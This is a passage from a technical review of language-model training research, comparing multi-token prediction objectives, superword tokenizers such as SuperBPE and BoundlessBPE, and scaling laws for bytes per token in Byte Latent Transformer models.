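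At about 1.5 billion parameters, LightMTP matched next-token prediction on loss (0.751 to 0.752 bits per byte against 0.751) and had practically the same average score over 22 tasks. It does not reach a given loss with less compute, but it avoids the penalty that standard multi-token prediction has at this size. On Countdown, looking eight tokens ahead raised accuracy from 46% to between 56% and 57%. The four-state version raised the score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, from 11.4% to 16.4% after fine-tuning. Part of the benefit for programming comes from more consistent code, as models trained to look ahead made fewer errors such as invalid syntax and undefined names.

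### Next concept prediction

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, also predict a vector, but the finished model keeps using the prediction. Their model, ConceptLM, works as follows:

1. It averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens, near the bottom of the network.
2. Two extra layers process these averages and predict the next group's average, which the paper calls a concept.
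3. The model adds the predicted concept to the hidden states of the tokens that follow, and the remaining layers predict the next token as usual.

The prediction has to be a mixture of learned vectors. The model cuts each concept into segments and keeps a list of 64 vectors for each segment. It predicts a weight for every vector and sums the weighted vectors. The extra layers process a quarter as many positions as ordinary layers, so together they use about half the compute of one ordinary layer, in both training and generation.

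Liu, Song and colleagues report that ConceptLM matches their largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using 81% of the compute, a multiplier of 1.23. Most of the gain seems to come from the architecture rather than the concept target. On web text, perplexity was 14.99 for the ordinary model, 14.94 with two more ordinary layers and 14.40 for ConceptLM. ContextLM, a similar model without the explicit concept target, reached 14.60, and its average task score was 45.0%, against 45.1% for ConceptLM.

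A test on a smaller model supports this. Removing the concept losses but keeping the extra layers left perplexity at 12.64 on one test set and lowered average accuracy only from 40.3% to 39.6%. An ordinary model trained with four-token prediction did worse, with a perplexity of 14.83 and an accuracy of 38.4%.

The gain almost disappeared when the method was added to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the model was trained on another 9.6 billion tokens. The modified model averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.5% for the original architecture after the same training.

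### Register tokens

*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) introduces MuToR, which still predicts exact tokens, but one at a time and at varying distances. MuToR inserts a special register token after each ordinary token and trains it to predict the token d places ahead, where d is drawn at random for each training sequence. The register's position number indicates the distance. Registers can draw on earlier ordinary tokens, but ordinary tokens cannot draw on registers, so the model works normally without them after training.

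The method adds only one embedding, about 2,000 parameters in a model with 2 billion. But putting a register after every token doubles the sequence length, which roughly doubles the compute.

Gerontopoulos and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% with registers, 40.7% with multi-token prediction and 38.9% with next-token prediction. Training the next-token model for twice as long lowered its score to 37.9%, so the extra compute alone does not explain the gain. This is weak evidence about pre-training, where a developer could use the extra compute to train on new text instead of repeating a small set of examples.

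Their only pre-training experiment used a 111-million-parameter image model. They measured quality by FID, the distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Adding registers after only some tokens made sequences about 30% longer, and the model reached an FID of 5.89 after 200,000 steps. The ordinary model used more compute and had only reached 6.18 after 360,000 steps. Whether language models would benefit in the same way is unknown.

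### The modded-nanogpt speedrun

In the modded-nanogpt speedrun, which Teoh cites, contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 processors. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, they cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025.

In December 2025, a record entry (varunneal, 2025; pull request 178 in the contest's code repository) used a multi-token loss. It averaged 119.76 seconds, 2.5% less than the 122.82 seconds the previous record took on the same machine.

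The entry adds no heads and at first trains the model's single output on the next three tokens at once, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. This target resembles the one in token order prediction, but doesn't need a second output matrix. An output trained this way gives the wrong next-token probabilities, so the weights on the second and third tokens shrink to zero during training, and the last phase uses only the next token. varunneal suggests that early training mostly teaches the model which short sequences of tokens are common, and that the extra targets act like a larger batch size that takes little extra compute.

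The same entry also used one set of values for both the embedding table and the output matrix during the first two-thirds of training, then gave them separate values. With the number of steps fixed, removing the multi-token loss raised the final loss by 0.0066, and removing the separation raised it by 0.0023. The multi-token loss therefore accounts for about three-quarters of their combined effect, or roughly 2% of the training time. Each result is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.0006 to 0.0015.

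This is a strict test because the measured time includes all the extra computation and many contestants have already tuned the baseline. The final loss must also meet the target when averaged over several finished runs, so one lucky run is not enough. But the model is tiny and trains for only two minutes, and the contest does not measure task scores, which is where multi-token prediction has helped larger models most. A second multi-token entry, *New Medium WR* (snimu, 2025), cut 9.93 seconds from the record on the contest's medium track. It also mixes each token's output state with the previous one's, so some of the saving may come from that change rather than from the extra targets.

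### Comparing the objectives

The gains below are relative to next-token prediction and come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Among the larger pre-training experiments, token order prediction has the largest gain relative to its overhead, but only one group's results support it so far.

| Method | Target | Extra training cost | Largest language model | Gain | Held equal |
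|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Tokens in the next 12 or 100 places | One head | 8 billion | +1.1 points with 12 tokens, −1.8 with 100 | Training tokens |
| Reverse model | Hidden state of a model that reads backwards | About 100% | 8 billion | +2.7 points | Training tokens |
| Token order prediction | Ranking of upcoming tokens | One output matrix, about 2% | 7 billion | +1.4 points | Training tokens, approximate parameters |
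| LightMTP | The model's own later hidden states | Up to 1% more parameters | 1.5 billion | None in loss; about +10 points on Countdown | Approximate training tokens |
| Next concept prediction | Average state of the next four tokens | About half a layer, also in generation | 1.5 billion from scratch; 8 billion with further training | +1.6 points from scratch; +0.4 with further training | Training tokens and parameters |
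| Register tokens | One token at a random distance | About 100% | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | +0.3 to 1.8 points | Fine-tuning data; compute also checked at 2 billion |
| Speedrun entry | Next three tokens, then two, then one | Slightly slower steps | 124 million | 2.5% less time, including other changes | Final loss and hardware |

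## Superword tokenizers and their first reported gains

Superword tokenizers put more text into each token instead of adding prediction targets. Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known version, SuperBPE, in March 2025. They reported that it raised task scores and reduced the compute needed to generate text.

### Why ordinary BPE stops improving

Ordinary BPE merges cannot cross a space, so no token can be longer than one word. Words average 4.68 bytes in the English text that Liu and colleagues held out for testing, so an ordinary BPE tokenizer could not exceed that many bytes per token there, even with an unlimited vocabulary. A vocabulary of 200,000 entries reaches 4.45 bytes per token, and most of the improvement comes before about 50,000 entries.

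BPE gets close to the limit so early because a small number of common words make up most of any text. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) found that vocabularies of 41,000 to 131,000 entries encode well over 90% of words and other basic chunks of text as single tokens. Further entries go to increasingly rare words. 57% of the tokens in the 200,000-entry BPE vocabulary are enough to encode 99% of the text.

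### SuperBPE's two stages

SuperBPE changes one rule of BPE partway through:

1. Merging starts as usual, within words only, and continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, the transition point.
2. Merging then continues from that vocabulary without the rule about spaces, until the vocabulary reaches its final size.

In the second stage, "of" and "the" can merge into one token, which can then merge with others to form longer phrases. SuperBPE splits "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way" into 7 tokens instead of 13, or 5.7 bytes per token instead of 3.1. On the held-out text, it passes the 4.68 bytes-per-token limit with about 12,000 vocabulary entries. With 200,000 entries and a transition point of 80,000, it reaches 6.63 bytes per token and uses a third fewer tokens than BPE.

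Dropping the rule from the start works worse. BPE always merges the most frequent pair and never revises a merge, and without the rule its early merges often join the end of one word to the start of the next. A final "e" and the space after it are a very common pair, but merging them makes it harder to form tokens for whole words and phrases later. The first stage avoids this by building words before phrases. Schmidt and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 18 tokenizers, in which the one that ignored word boundaries altogether led to the worst task scores.

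A later transition point leaves less room for superwords. With a transition point of 180,000, they take up only about a tenth of the vocabulary but still raise the average to 6.09 bytes per token. Most superwords are ordinary fragments of English, such as "in the long run", "depend on" and "case of".

The second stage counts phrases, so it is sensitive to duplicated text. One document in the sample repeated the same academic paper 2,224 times, and such repetition produced tokens such as "chunk-based processing". Liu and colleagues therefore shortened the longest 1% of documents and limited superwords to four words.

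Superwords can also make token counts more even across languages. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) built about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers covering 97 languages. Even when vocabulary size and the amount of training text were the same, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same content, partly because languages differ in how often they use spaces. Allowing merges across spaces lowered token counts overall and narrowed the gaps between languages.

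### BoundlessBPE and faster construction

BoundlessBPE, which Schmidt and colleagues developed at the same time as SuperBPE, can merge two neighbouring words as soon as each is a single token, so it has no transition point. At every step it performs the most frequent merge available, within a word or between words. It encodes "To be or not to be" as the three tokens "To be", "or not" and "to be". Superwords cannot contain numbers or punctuation.

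The algorithm also deletes leftover fragments. For example, once "between" is a token, "ween" hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so the algorithm removes it to free a place in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 131,072 entries, almost a third of all merges joined words, and the tokenizer averaged about 20% more bytes per token than ordinary ones. Schmidt and colleagues did not train any language models with it.

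Both methods were slow to train at first. The original superword programs kept whole documents in memory to track which words were neighbours, whereas ordinary BPE needs only a list of distinct words and their counts. BoundlessBPE needed 4.7 days of processor time for 1 gigabyte of text, compared with 59 seconds for ordinary BPE. SuperBPE took a few hours on 100 processors for 10 gigabytes. This is negligible next to the computation needed to train a large model, but it makes comparing many vocabularies slow.

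Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, reduced the time for 1 gigabyte to about ten minutes for either method. In their version, a superword can form only within a run of neighbouring words that are each a single token. The program can therefore cut documents into such runs and count identical ones, much as BPE counts identical words. BoundlessBPE then works in two phases:

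1. It runs ordinary BPE up to the full vocabulary size and records how often each merged pair occurred.
2. It goes through these merges in order, comparing the next one with the most frequent pair of neighbouring words. The more frequent of the two enters the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is full.

If the next ordinary merge occurred 900 times and "in fact" occurred 1,200 times, "in fact" is added first. Joining two words never changes the pair counts inside them, so the result is identical to the original algorithm's. SuperBPE would also produce the same vocabulary if it merged only whole words and added the same number of superwords. The original SuperBPE can merge any neighbouring tokens in its second stage, so the task scores of Liu and colleagues' models apply only approximately to the faster version.

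### What a larger vocabulary costs

A larger vocabulary increases the compute the output layer needs. In Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a vocabulary of 200,000 entries requires an output matrix with 0.82 billion parameters. By the 6N rule, this matrix accounts for about 11% of training compute.

Doubling the vocabulary would add another 11% to the compute per token. With ordinary BPE, it could remove at most 5% of the tokens because of the 4.68-byte limit, so compute per byte would rise. Superwords make a larger vocabulary worthwhile, at least for a model of this size. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 entries raises SuperBPE's average from 5.55 to 6.63 bytes per token. That removes 16% of the tokens and adds 9% to the compute for each, so compute per byte falls by about 9%.

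The output layer makes up a larger share of a small model. In Liu and colleagues' 1.9-billion-parameter design, the same change would add 26% to the compute per token and about 6% to the compute per byte. These estimates leave out attention and any effect on how well the model learns. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues released an English SuperBPE tokenizer with only 128,000 entries, which they recommend for future experiments.

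To avoid this cost, Huang, Zhu and colleagues enlarged only the input vocabulary in *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025). They first tested the idea on an artificial language with three characters. Reading three characters at a time helped models of every size, while predicting three at a time helped larger models and hurt smaller ones.

For real text, they add embeddings for short sequences of tokens. In "thanks for all", the input at "all" is the sum of the embeddings for "all", "for all" and "thanks for all". A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs, so the largest version uses 12.8 million rows and lets many sequences share a row. The model still has one position per ordinary token and predicts one ordinary token at a time, so the sequence it processes is no shorter and any saving has to come from better learning.

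With the larger input vocabulary, a 400-million-parameter model matched the training loss of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters after 400 billion tokens. The larger vocabulary lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.12 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.14 after 1 trillion. Huang and colleagues estimate from the training curves that this model reached the same loss 5.7 times as fast as the baseline, and the same scores on five tasks 2.6 to 3.9 times as fast.

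These are very large multipliers, but they don't account for memory. The embeddings added about 13 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model that had 1.3 billion. They increased the number of operations by less than 0.5%, but training ran 5% slower because processors had to exchange embeddings. The loss fell by 0.08, but the average task score rose by only 1.4 points. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss fell by about as much and the score rose by 0.7 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that the benefits of the added embeddings overlap with those of the mixture-of-experts design, which already gives a model many parameters that each token uses only occasionally.

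They also combined the larger input vocabulary with one of DeepSeek's sequential prediction modules. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the module made almost no difference by itself. Adding it to the larger input vocabulary raised the average task score by another 1.3 points, although the next-token loss was slightly worse.

### The 8-billion-parameter experiment

Liu and colleagues trained one BPE model and three SuperBPE models with 8.12 billion parameters each, following the recipe for OLMo 2, an openly released language model. Each model had a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, used 1.72 × 10²² FLOPs in training, and had the same context length in bytes. A fifth model, with 11.3 billion parameters, used SuperBPE and matched the BPE model in training compute and in inference compute per byte.

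| | BPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition point | none | 80,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Bytes per token | 4.46 | 6.63 | 6.33 | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| Context length in tokens | 4,096 | 2,756 | 2,884 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Training steps | 76,543 | 118,419 | 112,722 | 107,982 | 77,525 |
| Text read, relative to BPE | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
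| Inference compute, billion FLOPs per byte | 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.65 | 3.75 |

Each training step covers nearly the same number of bytes in all five models, so the amount of text each model was trained on is roughly proportional to its number of steps. The SuperBPE model with a transition point of 180,000 took 107,982 steps and the baseline took 76,543. The SuperBPE model was therefore trained on 41% more text, roughly 2.1 trillion bytes instead of 1.5 trillion, but only about 3% more tokens.

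Liu and colleagues report that inference takes 27% less compute, which matches the reduction in tokens. Their FLOP counts imply a saving of 29%, because each token also needs less attention compute when the context contains fewer tokens.

The models then took 30 tests. Twelve were multiple choice, and the other 18 required the model to write an answer, complete a text or produce a program.

| | BPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 8B (80,000) | SuperBPE, 8B (160,000) | SuperBPE, 8B (180,000) | SuperBPE, 11B |
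|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 multiple-choice tests | 43.8% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 53.6% | 51.9% |
| 18 other tests | 37.1% | 37.3% | 37.7% | 37.3% | 38.4% |
| All 30 tests | 39.8% | 42.9% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The best 8-billion-parameter SuperBPE model scored an average of 4.0 points higher than the baseline across 30 tests and did better on 25 of them. On MMLU, it scored 44.7%, compared with 36.5% for the baseline. The model that compressed text most had the smallest gain, although it was trained on the most text.

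Multiple-choice tests account for about 96% of the best model's total gain. Its scores rose by more than 20 points on ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on most tests that don't list possible answers. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.6% to 61.3%, while its HumanEval score fell from 15.9% to 13.4%. The largest loss was on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.6%.

All four SuperBPE models beat the baseline on average, so the gain does not depend on one lucky SuperBPE run. But there was only one baseline run, and if it happened to do badly on multiple-choice questions, all four comparisons would overstate the benefit. The significance tests Liu and colleagues report do not address this because they only cover variation between questions, not between training runs.

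### Higher scores without a lower loss

The best 8-billion-parameter SuperBPE model predicted text no better than the baseline, finishing at 0.7482 bits per byte compared with the baseline's 0.7465. With the exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, the difference corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 0.95. The gap is close to the variation between seeds that Meister measured in smaller models, and the additional ways of splitting text into superwords could also explain it. Even so, training on 41% more text brought no measurable improvement in the loss.

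Schaeffer and Koyejo list six studies, including this one, in which bits per byte and task scores disagree. Liu and colleagues think the disagreement here comes from how the loss is spread over tokens. Their SuperBPE model makes fewer predictions with a very low loss, because easy words such as "the", "of" and "to" are mostly merged into superwords. It also makes fewer predictions with a very high loss. If task scores depend mainly on tokens that are hard to predict, a model could score higher without a lower average loss.

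Liu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that SuperBPE scores 0.02 bits per byte better when they exclude the separate tokens "the", "of" and "to". But this exclusion favours SuperBPE even when both models predict the text equally well. Suppose each model needs 12 bits in total to encode the phrase " of the house", with its leading space.

| | BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each token | " of" 1 bit, " the" 1 bit, " house" 10 bits | " of the" 2 bits, " house" 10 bits |
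| Bits per byte, all tokens | 12/13 = 0.92 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| Bits per byte without separate "of" and "the" | 10/6 = 1.67 | 12/13 = 0.92 |

The exclusion removes the easy words from the BPE score but leaves them in the SuperBPE score, where they are part of a superword. The reversal is therefore not evidence that SuperBPE predicts the remaining text better.

The second piece of evidence is that SuperBPE has fewer very high losses, but part of this difference also comes from the calculation. Liu and colleagues divide each token's loss by the tokenizer's average bytes per token. A rare name with a loss of 20 bits under both models then counts as 4.5 bits per byte for BPE and 3.3 for SuperBPE. Dividing by the average is correct for the total loss over a whole text, but it makes individual hard tokens look easier for SuperBPE.

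The task scores don't fit the explanation well either. If SuperBPE were much better at hard tokens, it should do much better on TriviaQA and Jeopardy, where the answers are often unusual names. But it gained 0.7 points on TriviaQA and lost 0.3 on Jeopardy. The large gains came on multiple-choice tests.

A more likely explanation is that the SuperBPE models were better at the multiple-choice format. The baseline correctly answered 60.6% of TriviaQA questions, which have no options, but only 46.6% of ARC-Easy questions, which have four. On Winogrande, which has two options, it scored 47.3%, slightly below guessing. This suggests that it had learned many facts but was still poor at connecting a question to the right option. Many language models never learn to do this, and all 49 that Schaeffer and Koyejo tested on choosing an answer's letter scored at chance, whatever their tokenizer.

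If a model learns the multiple-choice format fairly suddenly, a small lead in training could raise its scores by many points. The gain would be real but a poor measure of the compute saved. Scoring the probability the model assigns to each answer's text, instead of the choice it generates, would help separate what the model knows from whether it has learned the format. Liu and colleagues use generated answers in all their evaluations.

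### A possible cause of the fall on LAMBADA

SuperBPE was ahead on LAMBADA for most of training, but its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.6% near the end. Liu and colleagues do not explain the fall. It may be related to the distortion they describe elsewhere in the paper, which occurs when a prompt ends in the middle of a token.

Their example has a vocabulary of A, B and AB. A model trains on equal numbers of the texts "AA", "AB" and "BB". When the first letter is A, the second should be A or B with equal probability. But the tokenizer always encodes "AB" as one token, so the token B never follows the token A in training, and the model learns that only A can follow the token A.

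Superwords make this problem more common in English. If the training text always encodes "for a living" as one token, a model given a prompt that ends in "for a" has almost never seen "living" come next. LAMBADA cuts every passage just before its last word, so it is especially prone to this problem. Many other tests end their prompts with a colon, and Liu and colleagues protected these by not allowing any token to contain a colon followed by a space.

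This can't be the whole explanation. The 11-billion-parameter model uses the same tokenizer and scored 75.8%, only 1.2 points below the baseline. Some of the larger fall is probably variation between checkpoints or runs. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) introduces ByteSampler, which lets a model continue from any sequence of bytes without forcing a token to end where the prompt does. If accuracy on LAMBADA recovered with ByteSampler, the prompt boundary would be the cause. Chat models avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply.

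### More text or a larger model

A developer can use the compute that superwords save for more text or a larger model. The 11-billion-parameter model is in one respect the better test of the tokenizer, because it was trained on almost the same amount of text as the baseline, with the same training and inference compute. Longer tokens allowed it to have 39% more parameters than the baseline within that compute.

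Its gains were also more even. It matched or beat the baseline on 28 of the 30 tests, and its average on tests without listed answers rose by 1.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the best smaller model. It reached 0.7445 bits per byte, slightly better than the baseline's 0.7465. The difference corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.05, though a single pair of runs is too few to establish a difference this small.

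Smaller experiments support the same ordering. Liu and colleagues trained BPE models with 680 million and 1.9 billion parameters for varying lengths, from about 20 to 80 tokens per parameter. They compared each with two SuperBPE models trained with the same compute. One had the same number of parameters, and the other was a larger model, with 910 million or 2.5 billion parameters, that matched the BPE model's inference compute.

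| | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| SuperBPE, same size | Lower loss than BPE | Higher loss than BPE |
| SuperBPE, larger model | Lower loss than BPE | Lower loss than BPE |

This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which the added loss from limited training shrinks as a model trains on more text. After longer training, the same-size SuperBPE model gains little from additional text, while the larger one still benefits from its size.

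The main experiment fits this pattern. Its 8-billion-parameter baseline trained on about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the usual 20. Liu and colleagues found that the SuperBPE model of the same size had a slightly higher loss than this baseline and the larger SuperBPE model had a lower one, as the small experiments would suggest for training of that length.

The differences in loss grew with longer training but shrank when model size and the number of tokens increased in proportion. Developers who train far beyond the compute-optimal point would therefore do better to use the savings for a larger model. Those whose model has to fit on a phone cannot do this, but they would still need less compute to generate text.

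## How many bytes a token should hold

Models trained with SuperBPE's longer tokens scored higher on many tasks but did not predict text better than ordinary BPE models of the same size. These results did not settle whether the best token length is longer or shorter than that of ordinary BPE tokens. Later research found that it is somewhat shorter for English text, at least when judged by loss.

### Why subword models beat byte models

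A model that reads single bytes usually does worse than a subword model trained with the same compute. Subwords differ from bytes in several ways, which Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) tested one at a time in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*. They trained a byte model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 105 billion bytes of educational web text, gave it one feature of a subword model, and measured how the validation loss changed.

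| Feature of subword models | How the byte model received it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More text for the same compute | Four bytes per position for the first half of training | Large, lasting improvement |
| Knowing where subwords end | A marker on each subword's last byte | Large improvement, but only while the markers were there |
| Knowing where subwords start | A marker on each subword's first byte | Smaller improvement, some of which remained without the markers |
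| Distances counted in subwords | One position number for all the bytes of a subword | Some improvement, little of it lasting |
| More embedding parameters | 71 million parameters for short byte sequences | Small improvement |
| Loss averaged per subword | A different weighting of the byte losses | Almost none |
| Predicting a whole subword at once | Subword targets for the first half of training | Worse |

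In the first of these tests, the model added up the embeddings of four neighbouring bytes at each position, so it processed four times as much text with the same compute. After switching back to single bytes, it soon overtook the ordinary byte model. Token superposition applies the same idea to ordinary tokens.

The boundary markers show that subwords also make prediction easier. A marker on the last byte of a subword leaks information about what follows, which is often a space. Ordinary tokenizers leak similar information. A model that receives the token "walk" can infer that the next letters are probably not "ing", because the tokenizer would then have encoded "walking" as one token. The byte model came to depend on the last-byte markers and gained no lasting benefit from them. It kept some of the benefit of first-byte markers, which carry no information about later text.

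The last result shows that whole-subword targets are a poor replacement for next-byte prediction. It is compatible with Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that predicting several bytes at once helps byte models, because they added targets and kept all the old ones. During subword training, Gigant and colleagues' model predicted subwords only from the last byte of each one and stopped predicting single bytes, so it had about one target for every five bytes.

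Most of the changes lasted for only half of training, and their effects may overlap, so the effects can't be added up. The experiment also doesn't show how long a token should be.

### The Byte Latent Transformer

With an ordinary tokenizer, a developer who wants longer tokens normally has to change the vocabulary, which changes the size of the output layer as well. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this with the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), an earlier design that groups bytes inside the network:

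1. A small encoder reads the bytes and combines each segment of several bytes into one vector, a latent token.
2. A large trunk processes the latent tokens, as it would process ordinary ones.
3. A small decoder turns the trunk's output back into predictions of single bytes.

A new segment starts wherever the next byte is hard to predict. In "the Milky Way", the first letter of each word is hard to guess and the later ones are easier, so segments often resemble words. Raising the threshold for "hard" gives fewer, longer segments. The researchers can therefore set the compression rate T to almost any value without changing the number of parameters.

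BLT's design also avoids both objections to bits per byte. Every BLT model predicts over the same 256 byte values, so untrained models all score 8 bits per byte. The model also assigns a probability to each byte, so there is no need to sum probabilities over different ways of splitting the text.

Generation is a weak point because the decoder still produces one byte at a time. In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026) gave a similar 373-million-parameter model a module that predicts the rest of a segment in parallel. On three of four tasks, it offered one of the best available trade-offs between speed and quality.

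Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 BLT models with 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, using budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and compression rates of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12. They also trained 320 models on subwords or characters. All the models trained on plain English text with a context of 8,192 bytes, so longer tokens did not increase the amount of text in context.

### Sixty bytes per parameter

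The first scaling law gives the best amount of text and the best model size for a budget. For each budget and compression rate, the team trained models of different sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took its lowest point. In the BLT models, the best number of bytes, B\*, followed

B\* = 11.1 × C^0.475 × T^0.479

Because C ≈ 6NB/T, the best number of parameters is

N\* = CT / 6B\* = 0.015 × C^0.525 × T^0.521

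The exponent of T in the first formula is close to 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.458 to 0.500. If developers should train on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the exponent would be 1 and the best model size would not depend on T. Bytes and parameters should therefore grow together as T rises. A developer who moves from 4.5 to 6 bytes per token should use the saved compute for about 15% more text and a 16% larger model.

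At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best ratio was 62 bytes per parameter in the BLT models, 59 in the subword models, and 60 in a third set of models with segments of equal length. Limisiewicz and colleagues present this ratio as a more general form of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but 60 bytes is only about 13 tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer and 10 with SuperBPE. They leave embeddings out of the parameter count, and including them would lower both figures further.

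The rule helps explain why Liu and colleagues' larger SuperBPE model had a lower loss than the smaller one. Their BPE baseline trained on about 180 bytes per parameter, three times the optimum. The SuperBPE model of the same size trained on about 255 bytes per parameter, and the larger one, with 11 billion parameters, on about 130.

### The best length falls as budgets grow

The second law gives the loss a model reaches when its size and data are at their best values:

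L\* = L₀ × C^γ + E + F × log²(C^δ × T / T₀)

The first term falls as compute grows, because γ is negative (−0.206 in the BLT models). E is a floor of about 0.70 bits per byte. The last term is the penalty for a poor compression rate, which is zero when T equals T₀/C^δ and grows as T moves above or below that value. In the BLT models δ is 0.035, so the best rate falls slowly, from 3.69 bytes per token at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. The rate with the lowest measured loss, in bits per byte, also falls as compute grows.

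| Compute (FLOPs) | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6 | T = 8 | T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.1790 | 1.1178 | 1.1025 | 1.1095 | 1.1272 | 1.1598 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0158 | 0.9694 | 0.9601 | 0.9631 | 0.9751 | 0.9993 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8741 | 0.8491 | 0.8483 | 0.8543 | 0.8650 | 0.8844 |

Four bytes is the best of the tested lengths at every budget, but two bytes is almost as good at the largest. To check the formula, Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted it to the runs up to 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted those at 2 × 10²¹. The typical error was 0.0086 bits per byte, compared with 0.0115 for a version with a fixed best length and 0.0260 for one that ignored length. Letting the best length vary therefore improved the predictions, but less than including length in the first place.

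The best rate declines much faster for the subword models, with δ at 0.129. It is 4.11 bytes per token at 10²⁰ FLOPs and, by the same formula, about 2.8 at 2 × 10²¹. The second figure is unreliable because none of the subword models had a rate between 1.01 and 3.71. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, 5,000 times the largest budget tested, the subword formula gives a nonsensical rate of less than one byte per token, while the BLT formula gives about 2.5.

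Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that shorter tokens help because the finished model then does more computation on the same text. The model also costs more to run, but a developer can offset that by making it smaller. A 3.3-billion-parameter BLT model with four-byte segments and a 6.7-billion-parameter one with eight-byte segments both need about 2.1 billion FLOPs per byte. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the smaller model scored 70.6% and the larger one 68.6%. On ARC's school science questions, eight-byte segments did as well as four-byte ones on the easy set but worse on the hard set.

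### SuperBPE and BPE at equal compute

The subword experiments compare BPE directly with SuperBPE. They also test a version of BPE that ignores 90% of its merges, which shortens tokens but leaves the output layer the same size. Each score in the table is the lowest bits per byte that any model reached with that budget and tokenizer.

| Compute (FLOPs) | BPE, 90% masked (3.71 bytes per token) | BPE (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) | Compute multiplier of SuperBPE |
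|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0381 | 1.0214 | 1.0273 | 0.91 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.9554 | 0.9461 | 0.9532 | 0.85 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.8942 | 0.8891 | 0.8976 | 0.77 |
| 10²¹ | 0.8665 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 | 0.73 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8466 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 | 0.67 |

The compute multipliers in the last column are estimates interpolated from the scores of Limisiewicz and colleagues, who do not give multipliers themselves. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, SuperBPE scored 0.8582. BPE scored 0.8659 with 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.8479 with twice as much, so SuperBPE's score lies 43% of the way between them. If BPE's loss falls evenly with the logarithm of compute, BPE would reach 0.8582 with 2^0.43 × 10²¹, or about 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Dividing this by 2 × 10²¹ gives a multiplier of 0.67. The multiplier at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is roughly 0.9, but that estimate requires extrapolating BPE's curve slightly below that budget.

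By this measure, longer tokens make training less efficient, and more so as budgets grow. The loss gap is only 1.2% at the largest budget, so a slight distortion in it would change the multiplier a lot.

The difference in vocabulary size is one possible source of distortion, since SuperBPE has 200,000 entries and BPE has 128,000. In a model with a 340-million-parameter trunk, everything outside the trunk, mostly the output layer, uses 46% of the compute with SuperBPE and 35% with BPE. With a 5.9-billion-parameter trunk, the shares are 12% and 8%. The larger vocabulary therefore puts SuperBPE at the greatest disadvantage at small budgets, where it comes closest to BPE. With vocabularies of equal size, its multiplier would probably start higher and fall more steeply.

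All runs used the same learning rate and a batch of 2 million bytes, whatever the model size or tokenizer. Each batch held about 440,000 BPE tokens but only 325,000 SuperBPE tokens, so each training step averaged over fewer predictions with SuperBPE. Tuning these settings separately for each tokenizer might have narrowed or widened the gap.

The BLT results suggest that segment length itself causes part of the penalty, since those models all have the same output vocabulary. The same interpolation gives six-byte segments a multiplier of 0.93 relative to four-byte ones at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 0.81 at 2 × 10²¹. The multiplier declines here too, but by less. Some of the rest of the penalty may arise because a text can be split into superwords in many ways, which makes the usual score overstate SuperBPE's loss.

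At the largest budget, the masked version of BPE beats full BPE by 0.0013 bits per byte, about the standard deviation that Meister found between seeds in smaller models. Limisiewicz and colleagues also call the difference small, and they base their claim about shorter tokens on the fitted law.

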